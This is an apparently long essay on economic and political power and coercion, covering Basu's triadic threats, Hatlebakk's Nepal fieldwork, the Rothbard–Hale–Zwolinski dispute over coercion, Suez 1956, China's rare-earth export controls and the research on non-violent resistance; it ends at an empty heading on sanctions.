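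By their definition, A has power over B if A can use sanctions, or the threat of them, to change B's actions to A's advantage, and B cannot do the same to A. They offer this as a sufficient condition, so power may also exist without it. The secretary's employer meets the condition because he can replace her the same day and loses nothing if she quits. An airline and a pilot with rare qualifications might not, since each could badly hurt the other by ending the contract. Baldwin objected to treating such a balance as an absence of power. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other with nuclear weapons, and he thought it odd to say that neither had any power over the other.

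### Palermo's criticism

The Italian economist Giulio Palermo (2014), in *Power, competition and the free trader vulgaris*, thinks Bowles and Gintis concede too much to their opponents. Bowles and Gintis trace the employer's power to a labour market with more applicants than jobs, which implies that the power would vanish if the market worked as the textbooks describe. In *Misconceptions of Power*, Palermo argues that Bowles and Gintis share Alchian and Demsetz's idea of power as the opposite of competition and disagree with them only about how much of each exists.

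Palermo follows Karl Marx in regarding competition as coercive. Someone who owns no land, tools or other means of production has to work for somebody, even if he is free to choose whom. On this view, power lies in the relation between two classes, and one cannot find it by studying a single employer and worker. Competition also compels employers, since a firm that treats its workers generously may lose out to one that does not. Palermo says that even giant monopolists cannot escape competition.

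Suppose a town has two employers, each offering a job worth 45,000, and a person with no job gets 10,000. A worker loses nothing by leaving one employer for the other, so neither can make him do anything the other wouldn't also require. But he would lose 35,000 by refusing to work for either. If both require a ten-hour day because neither could stay in business with a shorter one, he will work ten hours.

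Palermo is right that being able to change employers does not free the worker from needing one, and the calculation for a single job leaves out that 35,000. But if the employers have no choice either, it is harder to say whose will the worker is obeying. Class ownership alone also cannot explain, as the table above does, why the same worker, still without property, gets his way more often when jobs are plentiful. His dependence on employers in general can give them power over him once they act together, for instance by agreeing not to hire anyone one of them has dismissed.

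Such a blacklist works only if third parties cooperate. Vrousalis (2020) includes them in his account of structural power, which he describes as a relation between those who hold power, those subject to it, and "regulators", meaning norms or people in particular roles.

### Threats through a third party

*One Kind of Power* (Basu, 1986) shows how a third party can make someone accept a bargain that leaves him worse off. A labourer works for a landlord and buys goods from a merchant, who also sells to the landlord. In the usual economic model, the harshest landlord makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that is barely better for the labourer than not dealing with the landlord at all. Basu's landlord can impose worse terms by threatening that the merchant will stop selling to the labourer if he refuses.

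Suppose the landlord's bargain is worth −2 to the labourer, because the wage does not make up for the work, and trading with the merchant is worth 5. Without the threat, the labourer would refuse the bargain and keep the 5. With the threat, he gets −2 + 5 = 3 if he accepts and 0 if he refuses, so he accepts. The landlord could worsen the terms further, and the labourer would still do better to accept as long as the bargain was worth more than −5.

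The merchant has no quarrel with the labourer, but he won't serve a labourer who has refused the landlord, because the landlord would then stop buying from him. If the landlord's custom is worth 20 to him and the labourer's is worth 3, he will give up the 3 to keep the 20. The landlord only has to decline to trade. Basu thought that the labourer was nevertheless coerced, much like a mugging victim, because the labourer would have been better off if he had never met the landlord.

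The landlord's threat to the merchant may be a bluff. If the labourer refuses and the merchant keeps serving him, the landlord can punish the merchant only by giving up the 8 he gets from shopping there, with no prospect of getting the labourer's work in return. If the landlord cares only about this one occasion, he will keep shopping there. A merchant who foresees this will ignore the threat, and a labourer who foresees the merchant's response will refuse the bargain.

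Basu knew of this difficulty and replied that people do make such threats in real life. This reply is weak because people also make threats that fail. His remark that a landlord may have a reputation for vindictiveness is more useful. If the landlord makes 4 from each of ten labourers by this method, he would lose 40 once they stopped believing him, so it is worth giving up 8 to prevent that.

Magnus Hatlebakk (2011), in *Triadic power relations in rural Nepal*, found another answer by adding more merchants. With one landlord and several merchants, the threat is credible even if everyone meets only once, because the landlord loses little by dropping a merchant who has defied him if he can buy the same goods from another. The extra merchants therefore make it easier for the landlord to punish any merchant who serves the labourer, although having more merchants to choose from would normally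 protect the labourer.

Shops outside the landlord's reach protect the labourer if the cost of using them is low enough. In an earlier version of Hatlebakk's model, what the labourer gets by refusing the landlord depends on the cost of trading in outside markets. Suppose he can buy the same goods in another town. If the journey costs him 4, refusing leaves him with 5 − 4 = 1, which is less than the 3 he gets by accepting. If a new bus service cuts the cost to 1, refusing leaves him with 4, and the landlord can no longer impose the bargain.

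### Evidence from rural Nepal

Hatlebakk tested Basu's model on a national household survey in Nepal. In the hills, wages rose with the number of employers in a village, as they should if employers compete for workers. In the terai, the lowlands along the Indian border, the number of landlords made no difference to wages, and wages were lower for workers who lived in the village market area, where one would expect more competition for labour. This is hard to explain by ordinary competition but fits the model, because people near the market get more from other dealings in the village and so have more to lose if the landlord cuts them off.

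For *Attached Labor in Nepal* (2004), Hatlebakk visited five lowland villages where he expected low wages, to find out whether landlords made such threats. In two of them he found "attached" labourers, who worked for the same landlord all year, whenever the landlord needed them. Without asking about threats, he and his colleagues asked people why they did not work for a higher wage elsewhere, such as in the next village, and let them answer in their own words.

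In Takuwa, attached labourers earned 10 to 15 rupees a day plus food, while others in the village earned 20 rupees plus the same food. Counting the food, attached labourers earned about 37 rupees and the others about 44. Neither distance nor caste explains the gap. People on the higher wage worked fields a hundred metres from the attached labourers' houses, and members of the same low caste earned the full 20 rupees if they lived elsewhere in the village.

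The pay gap was wider in Parsadewadh, a long day's journey away. Attached labourers there got 2 kilograms of unhusked rice a day plus meals, but could have got 5 kilograms and the same meals outside the village. Most received a bonus of 80 kilograms after the harvest, which covered the 3-kilogram daily difference for only about 27 days. If they worked outside when their landlord needed them, they called it working "in the black market".

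Labourers in Parsadewadh most often gave loans as their reason for staying, followed by grazing rights, use of a well, and work at harvest and in the off-season. In Takuwa, people mostly said that the landlords would otherwise stop helping them. These answers are good evidence that people accept low wages to keep other things they depend on. They are weaker evidence for Basu's triangle, because Hatlebakk found that merchants and other outsiders were not necessarily involved, though several landlords seemed to support each other's threats.

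The interviews also do not show that the labourers would have been better off without the landlords. A landlord who supplies loans and winter work may pay a low summer wage in return, and a family might reasonably prefer 37 rupees with credit to 44 without. The pressure was also not purely economic. Of the 12 attached labourers interviewed in each village, two in Takuwa and four in Parsadewadh mentioned more direct threats, and one of them spoke of beatings.

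People's outside options can be a product of the system they want to leave. *The effects on agrarian contracts of a governmental intervention into bonded labor* (Hatlebakk, 2006) examines western Nepal after the government freed bonded labourers there. Landlords who had relied on bonded labour switched to sharecropping, in which a tenant farms the land for part of the crop. Hatlebakk explains the old contracts partly by the fact that local economic conditions determined what a labourer could earn from casual work. Emerson's rule correctly describes such a labourer as dependent, but it doesn't explain who or what made his alternatives so poor.

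### Dependence on one another

People's dependence on each other can also keep them obedient, even when they hardly need the person they obey. Basu imagined a king who demands tribute and treats as disloyal anyone who refuses to pay or trades with a disloyal person. Suppose that someone who refuses gains 10 by keeping his tribute, loses 2 from the king's displeasure, and loses 15 if all his trading partners abandon him. If he expects everyone else to stay loyal, refusing would leave him 7 worse off, so he pays. Refusing would still leave him 5 worse off if the king could do nothing to him. His trading partners would shun him only because they expect to be shunned if they don't.

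Basu's case resembles that of the ten guards who would all mutiny if each knew how the others felt, except that his subjects need no weapons to punish one another. He took the idea from George Akerlof's 1976 model of caste, in which people follow caste rules for fear of becoming outcasts. He thought it also explained the behavior of a greengrocer described by the Czech writer Václav Havel. The greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his window, and his superiors would harass him for taking it down, although neither he nor they believe it.

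In another of Basu's models, a man controls nothing that anyone needs but gets his way because people think he does. Basu had in mind the fixers of Delhi, where a telephone line could take six years to arrive unless one knew the right person. Suppose each official in a group issues one kind of permit and wants a permit that a colleague issues. The permit he wants is worth 5 to him, and each permit he issues improperly causes him guilt equal to a loss of 2. The fixer gets him the permit he wants and asks for two in return, one to give to another official and one to keep. The official complies because he gains 5 − 4 = 1. The fixer starts with nothing and collects permits, but only as long as the officials believe he can deliver. He would have no role if the officials sold permits openly for cash or kept strictly to the rules.

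### Rewards as power

The fixer threatens nobody, and every official gains by dealing with him, so some sociologists would say he has no power over them. Peter Blau limited power to threats and punishments, to distinguish a customer who buys a ring from a gangster who takes it at gunpoint. George Homans disagreed, and argued that a man who offers good pay has power over the people who eagerly accept it.

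Baldwin agreed with Homans and gave the example of a customer who wants a loaf of bread from a shopkeeper. The customer could pull out a gun, beg, offer a million dollars, or pay the marked price. Under Dahl's definition, each is an attempt to exercise power, and paying the marked price is the most sensible. Governments do the same kind of thing when they give foreign aid in return for votes at the United Nations.

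Baldwin argued that willingness depends on the price. He was answering the objection that the shopkeeper sells willingly, while power works against people's will. Very few professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but nearly all would for a million. Asking what they are willing to do makes little sense without naming the pay, and anyone trying to influence them is trying to change what they are willing to do.

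Baldwin is right that inducement belongs with other ways of getting people to act, but Dahl's measure exaggerates the customer's power. The shopkeeper is certain to hand over the loaf if he is offered the price and certain not to otherwise, so M is 1, the highest possible score. Emerson's rule gives a more believable answer. If other customers are waiting, the shopkeeper barely depends on this one, so this customer could not get him to sweep the pavement or even take a few cents off the price. A customer who bought nine-tenths of the shop's bread could probably get him to do both, though each purchase would look the same as anyone else's.

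Repeated rewards can turn an ordinary customer or donor into someone the recipient depends on, partly by changing what the recipient expects. Baldwin suggested that hostages sometimes thank hijackers for sparing them because, over a long captivity, they have come to expect death and see survival as a gift. Conversely, people who have come to rely on a gift may experience its end as a punishment.

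People who accept a benefit can come to depend on it. Suppose a foundation offers a youth club 20,000 a year. In the first year the club can say no and carry on as before. It accepts, leases a hall for 10,000 a year, and stops collecting the subscriptions that used to bring in 8,000. In the fifth year the foundation asks it to cancel a speaker. If the club refuses and loses the grant, it will have no subscriptions and will still owe rent on the hall, so it will be worse off than if it had never taken the money. The foundation's request therefore carries a threat that its original offer did not, although the sum is the same and the foundation may never have planned to use the grant this way.

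Regular payment does not always have this effect. If the club had spent each grant on camping trips and kept collecting subscriptions, it could refuse in the fifth year almost as easily as in the first. A second donor would also make it easier to refuse. The foundation might even depend on the club, if it had put the club on the cover of its annual report and could not easily explain why it had stopped paying.

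## Whether refusing to deal with someone is coercion

Whether a threat to stop dealing with someone is coercive depends on the baseline for judging whether they are made worse off, and the main positions in the dispute use different baselines. A foundation that threatens to end its grant to a youth club threatens only to stop giving away its own money, and an employer who threatens to dismiss a worker threatens only to stop buying their labour. Nobody has a duty to trade with everyone who wants to, so it can seem odd to call such threats coercive.

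### The right to refuse an exchange

The American economist Murray Rothbard thought that refusing to deal with someone is never coercive. In *Power and Coercion*, a chapter published by the Mises Institute, he wrote that "economic power" is simply the right to refuse an exchange. An employer who dismisses a worker stops exchanging money for labour, just as a shopper may stop buying eggs from a shop. Everyone, including the worker, has this right. Rothbard wanted to reserve the word "coercion" for violence and the threat of it.

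Rothbard supported his position with a case in which A refuses to make an exchange with B, and B pulls out a gun and orders A to make it. Either B is committing unjust violence, or he is justly defending himself against A's coercion. Rothbard argued that people who want the government to restrain both violence and economic power have to choose between these views, because the police cannot protect both men. If they side with B, he argued, they must accept slavery, since a ban on refusing exchanges would also ban refusing to work.

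The dilemma works only if coercion always entitles its victim to respond with violence. A woman who tells her brother that she will never speak to him again unless he leaves his wife may be coercing him, but he has no right to point a gun at her. One can therefore think that A's refusal is coercive and that B's use of a gun is unjust. Rothbard could answer that police would enforce any law against economic pressure, so a minimum wage also relies on the threat of force. But the law could still be justified if the pressure is bad enough, which it may be in some cases and not in others.

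Friedrich Hayek, another defender of free markets, wrote that the conditions someone sets for a service are not coercive unless the service is "crucial to my existence or the preservation of what I most value" (quoted in *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*). His examples of coercion included the owner of the only spring left in an oasis after the others dried up, and a mine manager who bullies a man he dislikes in a town with no other work.

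Rothbard replied in *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion* (Mises Daily) that the owner of the spring had not poisoned the other springs and that the miners were free to leave. He also borrowed an objection from Ronald Hamowy. If a man cares about his social standing above all else, a host who will invite him to a party only if he washes the china is coercing him by Hayek's test. This is a fair objection to the words "what I most value", but it does not apply to the case of the spring. Kiener reports that the philosopher Serena Olsaretti judges how bad a threat is by an objective list of needs, which would presumably include water but not party invitations.

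### Moral and non-moral baselines

Rothbard's full definition of coercion is the invasive use or threat of physical violence against someone's person "or (just) property". Because of the word "just", we have to know who ought to own something before we can say who is coercing whom. A man who quietly picks apples in an orchard hurts nobody, but if the orchard rightly belongs to someone else, Rothbard would count him as the aggressor and the guard who throws him out as a defender. If the owner had stolen the orchard from the picker, the guard would be the aggressor. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski makes this criticism in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026). If calling an exchange "non-coercive" already assumes that the existing division of property is just, that label cannot help show that the division is just.

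Rothbard was using a moral baseline, meaning what ought to happen, and there is a good argument for doing so. In *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018), the philosopher Michael Garnett describes two pharmacists, each asking $50 for medicine that a customer urgently needs. The first runs a private shop and charges a reasonable price. The second receives public money to hand out the medicine free and wants a bribe. Both customers have little choice but to pay, but only the second could reasonably demand his money back on the ground that the pharmacist coerced him, because he already had a right to the medicine.

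This difference can disappear under a non-moral baseline, such as what usually happens. If every public pharmacist in the country took bribes, the customer would be no worse off than he expected.

### Hale's argument

Robert Hale, a lawyer and economist at Columbia University, wanted a meaning of "coercion" that involved no moral judgement at all. Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, was reviewing a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to prevent private compulsion but otherwise to leave most of the economy alone. Hale argued that Carver's own system was full of compulsion:

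1. Property law does more than prevent violence. It also forbids people to use a thing peacefully unless its owner agrees.
2. The owner can lift this prohibition or keep it, so he can demand something for lifting it. He may want five cents for a bag of peanuts, or hard work for a low wage.
3. Someone without property has to eat, but other people own all the food and are unlikely to give it away.
4. He cannot grow food or make goods to sell, because other people own the land and the machines too.
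5. He therefore has to work for some owner on terms that the owner accepts, or starve.

Hale concluded that the law of property coerces people into working for factory owners. He thought each employer had only part of this coercive power, because an employer's threat to withhold wages is effective in proportion to how hard it is to get a job elsewhere.

Workers can also threaten employers. An employer who could not lose his workers would still feed them enough to keep them efficient, as he would his horses. Unless he is being generous, he pays more than that only because they might work elsewhere or not at all. Hale called this coercion too, and described income in general as the price people pay one another for not using their coercive weapons.

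He insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. If the word covered only threats to break the law, every legal system would forbid all private coercion by definition, and there would be no point in asking whether a particular system did so. If it covered only threats to do something immoral, people would reason in a circle, calling a strike coercive because they disapproved of it and then disapproving of it because it was coercive.

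Rothbard pointed out that without the Ford Motor Company there would be no Ford job for anyone to lose, which suggests an objection to Hale. The worker in Hale's argument is worse off than he would be if he could freely use the land, food and machines that already exist, but he may be better off than if nobody had ever cleared the land or built the machines. Hale's five steps don't establish which comparison is right. They do show that owners can get people to do things by controlling what those people need. That is a form of power, but many people mean more than that by coercion.

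### Kidneys and factories

Zwolinski thinks that Hale's argument also applies to rights over one's own body. Such a right lets its holder exclude others, the state enforces it, and it limits what other people can do. By Hale's reasoning, a woman who keeps both her kidneys coerces a patient who will die without one. Zwolinski considers this absurd and concludes that something must be wrong with Hale's concept of coercion.

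Hale, however, was mainly concerned with owners who lift a prohibition in return for obedience. The kidney example is not a close parallel, because a woman who simply refuses is not trying to get the patient to do anything. A closer parallel would be a woman who offers her kidney on condition that the patient sign over his house, and calling that coercive is much less absurd. Zwolinski also mentions a person who refuses to work without pay, but Hale had already said that workers coerce employers in this way.

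Zwolinski considers the reply, on Hale's behalf, that "coercion" is purely descriptive, so his examples sound absurd only to people who assume that coercion is bad. He answers that a purely descriptive concept cannot support criticism of markets. Hale wrote that handing control of a factory to officials or a union would merely transfer the constraint to different people, and that neither Carver's system nor communism involved less coercion than the other. Zwolinski infers that, on this view, Sweden and North Korea must contain equal amounts of coercion, so the concept cannot help anyone choose between them.

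This is a good answer to recent writers who quote Hale to condemn markets, such as the conservative Sohrab Ahmari, who has compared private economic power to tyranny. It is less damaging to Hale himself, because he had other grounds for choosing between arrangements. Samuels (1973), in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, drew on Hale's private papers and published work. He found that Hale used "unjustifiable coercion" for coercion that there are separate reasons to condemn, and that Hale wanted the law to restrict less important liberties to protect more important ones.

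Hale's favourite court case shows how he thought about such choices. Cedar trees in Virginia carried a disease that did them no harm but destroyed the fruit of nearby apple trees. State law required owners to destroy infected cedars near orchards, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The judges pointed out that doing nothing would also have been a choice, since the apple growers would then have suffered the loss. Hale had no formula for ranking liberties, but he did not need one to judge some societies better than others, such as Sweden over North Korea.

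### Zwolinski's graded alternative

Zwolinski also begins by asking a factual question, whether someone restricts another person's options through power that institutions enforce. He then judges how much the restriction matters by the importance of the lost options, the alternatives that remain, and how directly the compulsion acts on the person. By these criteria, a homeowner who keeps strangers off her lawn coerces them only trivially, while forced labour is extremely serious coercion. Hale also separated description from judgement, so their views are closer than Zwolinski suggests. Zwolinski's main advance is to specify what the judgement should consider.

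Grading also helps with Rothbard's dilemma. Rothbard imagined an epidemic in a community with only one doctor, who refuses to treat anyone or charges a very high price. If this is coercion, he argued, the patients may enslave the doctor. On Zwolinski's account, the refusal is serious because lives are at stake and the patients have nowhere else to go, but forcing the doctor to work would take direct control of his body. One can therefore criticise the refusal without approving of enslaving the doctor. Zwolinski gives no rule for weighing the factors, so people who agree about the facts may still disagree about how serious a case is.

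Zwolinski's definition also needs correcting, because it requires institutional backing. When he summarised the article in a newsletter under the same title, a reader objected that a robber who demands "your money or your life" is coercing his victim even if every institution opposes him. Zwolinski could answer this objection by dropping the requirement, since none of his three factors depends on it.

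### The power-definition paradox

The Leipzig economist Harald Wiese raised a similar problem about power itself in *The Shapley-Emerson framework and the power-definition paradox* (2012). He started from Emerson's rule that power comes from dependence. One might measure dependence by how much each side would lose if the other withdrew.

In Wiese's example, one person owns a left glove and four others own a right glove each. A single glove is worth nothing, and a pair is worth, say, 100. Wiese predicts what each person will get by using the Shapley value, which is the average amount a person adds when the five join a group one at a time, taken over every possible order. The left-glove owner adds 100 unless he joins first, which happens in a fifth of the orders, so he gets 80. A right-glove owner adds 100 only if she joins second, right after the left-glove owner. This happens in one order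 out of twenty, so she gets 5.

The left-glove owner and any one right-glove owner would each lose 5 if the other withdrew, even though he seems to have much more power. His payoff would fall from 80 to 75, and hers from 5 to 0. These losses are equal for any two players in any game if the Shapley value determines the payoffs. Here they are equal because the left glove's price is already so high that a buyer keeps little of what she could have gained, and so has little to lose.

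Wiese concludes that saying who has power over whom requires a value judgement, for instance that the seller and his buyer should split the 100 equally. Compared with that split, the seller gains 30 and the buyer loses 45. Wiese calls this requirement the power-definition paradox.

Wiese is right that measuring losses from withdrawal can hide power, because people on harsh terms have less to lose by leaving. But comparing what the seller gets when there are more or fewer buyers can also reveal that power, without any value judgement about a fair price. By the same formula, the seller would get 50 if he faced one buyer instead of four, so competition among buyers is worth 30 to him. The equality of losses also depends on using the Shapley value, and Wiese acknowledges that other methods may give less clear results.

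### A sole employer in a remote town

Suppose a mine is the only employer in a remote town. The manager tells a miner to spend his Sundays painting the manager's house without pay, or lose his job. The miner's contract allows the company to dismiss him at any time. He has no savings and cannot afford to move, so he paints the house.

| Position | Is the manager coercing the miner? | What could change the answer |
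|---|---|---|
| Rothbard | No | The company turns out to have stolen the mine from the miner |
| Hale | Yes, though this alone does not condemn him | The miner would have painted the house anyway |
| Zwolinski | Yes, and seriously | Another employer opens nearby, which would make it less serious |

Rothbard's definition of coercion depends on the history of the property and ignores the miner's alternatives. Rothbard's answer would stay the same if ten other mines opened next door, although the miner could then safely refuse the manager's demand. It might change if an old deed showed that the miner's family owned the land, although the miner would depend on his wage as much as before. The definition may help to decide who should own the mine, but it does not help to explain why the miner obeys.

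Zwolinski treats a company town as serious on all three of his factors. He is plainly right about the importance of the wage and the lack of alternatives. Directness is more doubtful, because nobody uses physical force on the miner. Zwolinski rates it high because the employer can dismiss workers at will and control much of their daily lives, but that is domination, which is different from physical compulsion.

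Garnett can explain why people disagree about such cases. He describes a man who accepts a dangerous, badly paid job because he would otherwise starve. The employer may violate none of the man's rights, so defenders of capitalism can reasonably deny that the employer coerces him in the sense that would invalidate the contract. Socialists can also be right that the man is subject to another person's will, which is bad for him even if nobody has wronged him. Garnett adds that the man is less subject to an employer's will when employers compete for workers.

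Whether the manager counts as threatening the miner also depends on the baseline. Losing his job would leave the miner worse off than he was last week, but not worse off than if nobody had ever opened the mine. Someone who prefers the second comparison can deny that the manager is making a threat, but this doesn't change what the manager can get the miner to do. If the miner had no chance of painting the house unasked, and a 0.9 chance once the manager said he would otherwise be fired, the manager's power would be 0.9 by Dahl's measure on either baseline.

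Rothbard also denied this. He thought people should speak of political power only where someone uses violence, and that Ford's power was power over nature, meaning the ability to produce things. But a company's ability to produce things can also give it power over people who need a share of what it produces. Rothbard may be right that the manager is not coercing the miner, but the manager still uses this kind of power to get his house painted.

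## Cases in which the side with less armed force prevailed

Britain in 1956, the United States in 2025 and a number of dictators in between all gave ground to pressure that consisted mainly of refusing to lend, sell or obey. Unlike the miner who paints his manager's house, who could hardly fight the company for his job, these governments had soldiers and could in principle have used them to take what they needed or to punish whoever was withholding it. If violence decided every conflict in the end, they would have given way only to opponents who could hurt them more.

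### Suez, 1956

On 26 July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel planned to retake the canal by force. Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October, Britain and France began bombing Egypt two days later, and their troops landed on 5 November. The next day Britain agreed to a cease-fire. On 3 December it announced that its troops would leave, and the following April Egypt reopened the canal under its own control.

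The United States, which had demanded the withdrawal, was much stronger than Britain, but it withheld money and used no force. *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton, 2001) explains why Britain needed the money. The government had fixed the pound at $2.80, and when others sold pounds, the Bank of England had to buy them with its dollar reserves to hold that price. It tried to keep at least $2 billion because it assumed that traders would read anything less as a sign of devaluation. Traders who expect a devaluation sell at once, which drains the reserves faster, so even a modest loss near the $2 billion line was dangerous. *A War on Two Fronts*, by the blogger eoinaldo, gives reserve losses of $57 million in September, $84 million in October and $279 million in November.

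Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, had counted on American help. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) could also lend, but its rules forbade loans to cover a large and sustained outflow of capital, which was essentially Britain's problem. A big loan therefore depended on American support. On 22 November, in a telegram reproduced in The National Archives' *Suez and the United States*, Macmillan warned George Humphrey, the American Treasury Secretary, of an economic disaster for the free world and a victory for the communists. Humphrey replied that help would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations", which had called for a withdrawal.

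Macmillan would have to announce on 4 December that the reserves had fallen below $2 billion, so on 3 December the cabinet promised to have all troops out by 22 December. Humphrey had until then resisted any IMF loan above $561 million, but that same day he proposed a package of $1.3 billion, and the run on the pound soon ended.

The political scientist Robert Pape rejects this explanation in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and attributes the British and French retreat to Soviet nuclear threats. On 5 November the Soviet Union sent the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, a letter hinting at a rocket attack. That night President Eisenhower telephoned Eden and demanded a cease-fire. Eden told his French counterpart that he could not go on without the United States. On 7 November Eden wrote to Eisenhower about the danger of a major war and did not mention money.

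Pape also found a serious error in the best-known evidence for the financial explanation. Macmillan wrote in his memoirs that he had told the cabinet on 6 November of a $280 million loss in a single week. According to British Treasury records, that week's loss was $85 million. The $280 million figure is close to the loss for all of November, and *A War on Two Fronts* also wrongly places the whole month's loss in the first few days.

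The cabinet therefore had less reason to panic about the pound on 6 November than Macmillan claimed. But Eden's letter is weak evidence that Soviet rockets decided the matter. A prime minister explaining himself to an ally had good reason to write about the Soviet danger and leave out his financial troubles. The letter also discusses the danger that Soviet support for Egypt might lead to a wider war, not the danger of an attack on Britain. On the telephone, Eisenhower himself threatened Anglo-American solidarity. If Eden did fear the Soviet Union, he needed American protection, so the United States could withhold military help as well as dollars.

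Financial pressure explains the British withdrawal much better than it explains the cease-fire. British troops stayed in Egypt for weeks after the cease-fire. Pape accepts that the United States blocked IMF money in late November to hurry them out, but discounts this because, in his view, the main crisis was over. For Egypt the crisis continued, because it could not recover the whole canal until the troops left.

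### China's rare-earth controls

In 2025 China used its dominance in refining rare earths, a group of 17 metals, to put pressure on the United States. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on goods from around the world, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven of these metals. They include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October China announced controls on five more, and on some processing equipment and battery materials. It also claimed the right to control products that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

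Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, but he and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce when they met in South Korea at the end of October. China suspended the October controls for a year. It also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. The United States dropped the threatened tariff and halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. It also suspended for a year new port fees on Chinese ships and a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

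Rare earths cannot explain all these concessions, because China also promised to buy soybeans and to restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl. The suspension of the subsidiaries rule looks most like a direct exchange, since each side gave up an export control it had announced only weeks before. China gained these concessions while keeping its April licensing system, which lets it delay shipments.

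The truce is still temporary. On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* describes this as part of a broader pause in trade measures during negotiations. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China also extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, to 27 January. China still bans exports of these minerals to American military users. In late November the United States announced plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on China.

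The United States has the stronger armed forces, but it could not have seized Chinese refineries without a war against a nuclear power. China's weapons therefore protected its export controls without being used. They do not explain the timing of the truce, because China had the same weapons in 2023, when it won no such concessions. By October 2025, however, American manufacturers faced losing supplies they could not quickly replace. China's advantage may not last, since every new restriction gives buyers another reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

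### Sharp's theory of non-cooperation

A ruler needs clerks to keep records, engineers to run the power stations, taxpayers to fund him and police to punish anyone who refuses to obey. If enough of them stop, he can no longer govern. Hume and Arendt had already stressed this dependence, and the American political scientist Gene Sharp made it the basis of *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Sharp listed 198 methods of non-violent action, including strikes, boycotts and symbolic protests.

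He distinguished three ways in which such action can succeed. Suppose a governor taxes salt and people refuse to pay. In conversion, the governor comes to agree that the tax is unjust. In accommodation, he still thinks the tax is just, but drops it because collecting it costs more than it brings in. In non-violent coercion, he wants to keep the tax but cannot, because his collectors and police have stopped working.

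Sharp's "coercion" is closer to what Lucas called force, because it leaves the governor no choice. Accommodation can fit Nozick's account of coercion better, because the governor may give in to avoid a loss the protesters have threatened. Sharp's coercion and accommodation are both non-violent, but only conversion leaves the governor's decision free of pressure.

The theory, like Hume's and Arendt's arguments, is weaker where a ruler needs few of his subjects, for instance because his income comes from an oil field run by foreign engineers.

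### Violent and non-violent campaigns compared

Sharp argued largely from historical examples. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared violent and non-violent resistance using data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. Stephan and Chenoweth left out movements for social reform, such as the American civil rights movement. They counted a campaign as successful if it had a discernible effect and achieved its stated aim within two years of ending. By this standard, 53 per cent of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

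Stephan and Chenoweth proposed several reasons why non-violent campaigns succeeded more often than violent ones. More people will join a campaign that does not ask them to kill. Shooting unarmed people can turn the public and foreign governments against a regime. Officials and soldiers can also change sides more safely if the opposition is not trying to kill them. Among campaigns that faced violent repression, the non-violent ones were more than six times as likely to achieve full success. Mass defections from the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. But the study did not find that non-violent methods made such defections significantly more likely, so the data did not support the part of the explanation about defections.

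Stephan and Chenoweth's way of collecting campaigns may have exaggerated the difference. They took violent campaigns mostly from a list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and non-violent ones from books about non-violent movements, with additions from experts. A protest that the police broke up in its first week would probably appear in neither. They name a possible bias towards success as the study's major limitation.

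If 53 of every 100 recorded non-violent campaigns succeeded, the true success rate would be 26 per cent only if about 104 failures went unrecorded for every 100 campaigns recorded. That many is possible, since most protests never grow large. But the list of wars also leaves out small armed groups that the police caught early, and adding those would lower the success rate for violence too.

Stephan and Chenoweth also counted mainly non-violent campaigns as non-violent, and Chenoweth later estimated that about 40 per cent of such campaigns had a violent fringe. The 53 per cent success rate therefore includes campaigns in which some participants used violence, although Chenoweth believes that violent fringes usually make success less likely.

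Finally, organisers may prefer peaceful protest where the ruler is already weak and take up arms where protest looks hopeless, which would make peaceful protest look more effective than it is. Chenoweth replies that non-violent campaigns still do better after allowing for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. Allowing for these factors helps, but the measures can miss things that organisers knew at the time, such as rumours that the army was wavering.

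### The fall in success rates

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Of those that had ended, 51 per cent of the non-violent campaigns and 26 per cent of the violent ones had succeeded. The success rate of non-violent campaigns fell from as high as 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent after 2010. The rate for violent campaigns fell to 8 per cent, so non-violent ones still succeeded about four times as often. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay) dates the start of the decline to 2001.

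Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, estimates that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have ended in defeat. These movements are a narrower group than all campaigns to remove a government or gain independence, so the estimate is not directly comparable with the 34 per cent.

Chenoweth attributes the decline in non-violent movements' success mainly to changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of a country's population in the 1990s, but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers using social media can fill a square quickly without building an organisation that can plan a strike or negotiate. The share of non-violent movements with violent fringes rose from about a third to more than half. Chenoweth gives less weight to the possibility that governments have become better at repression, but the two explanations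 are hard to separate. Governments send agents into movements to provoke violence and use the internet to find organisers, so they may have caused some of the changes in the movements.

Some movements faced rulers whose forces were willing to shoot. In 2011 Bahrain's monarchy, backed by Saudi troops, crushed a largely peaceful uprising. In Syria the same year, Bashar al-Assad used the army against protesters, and the conflict became a civil war in which he used chemical weapons. In Serbia in 2000, by contrast, the security forces ignored orders to shoot demonstrators, and President Slobodan Milošević fell.

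### How often economic sanctions work

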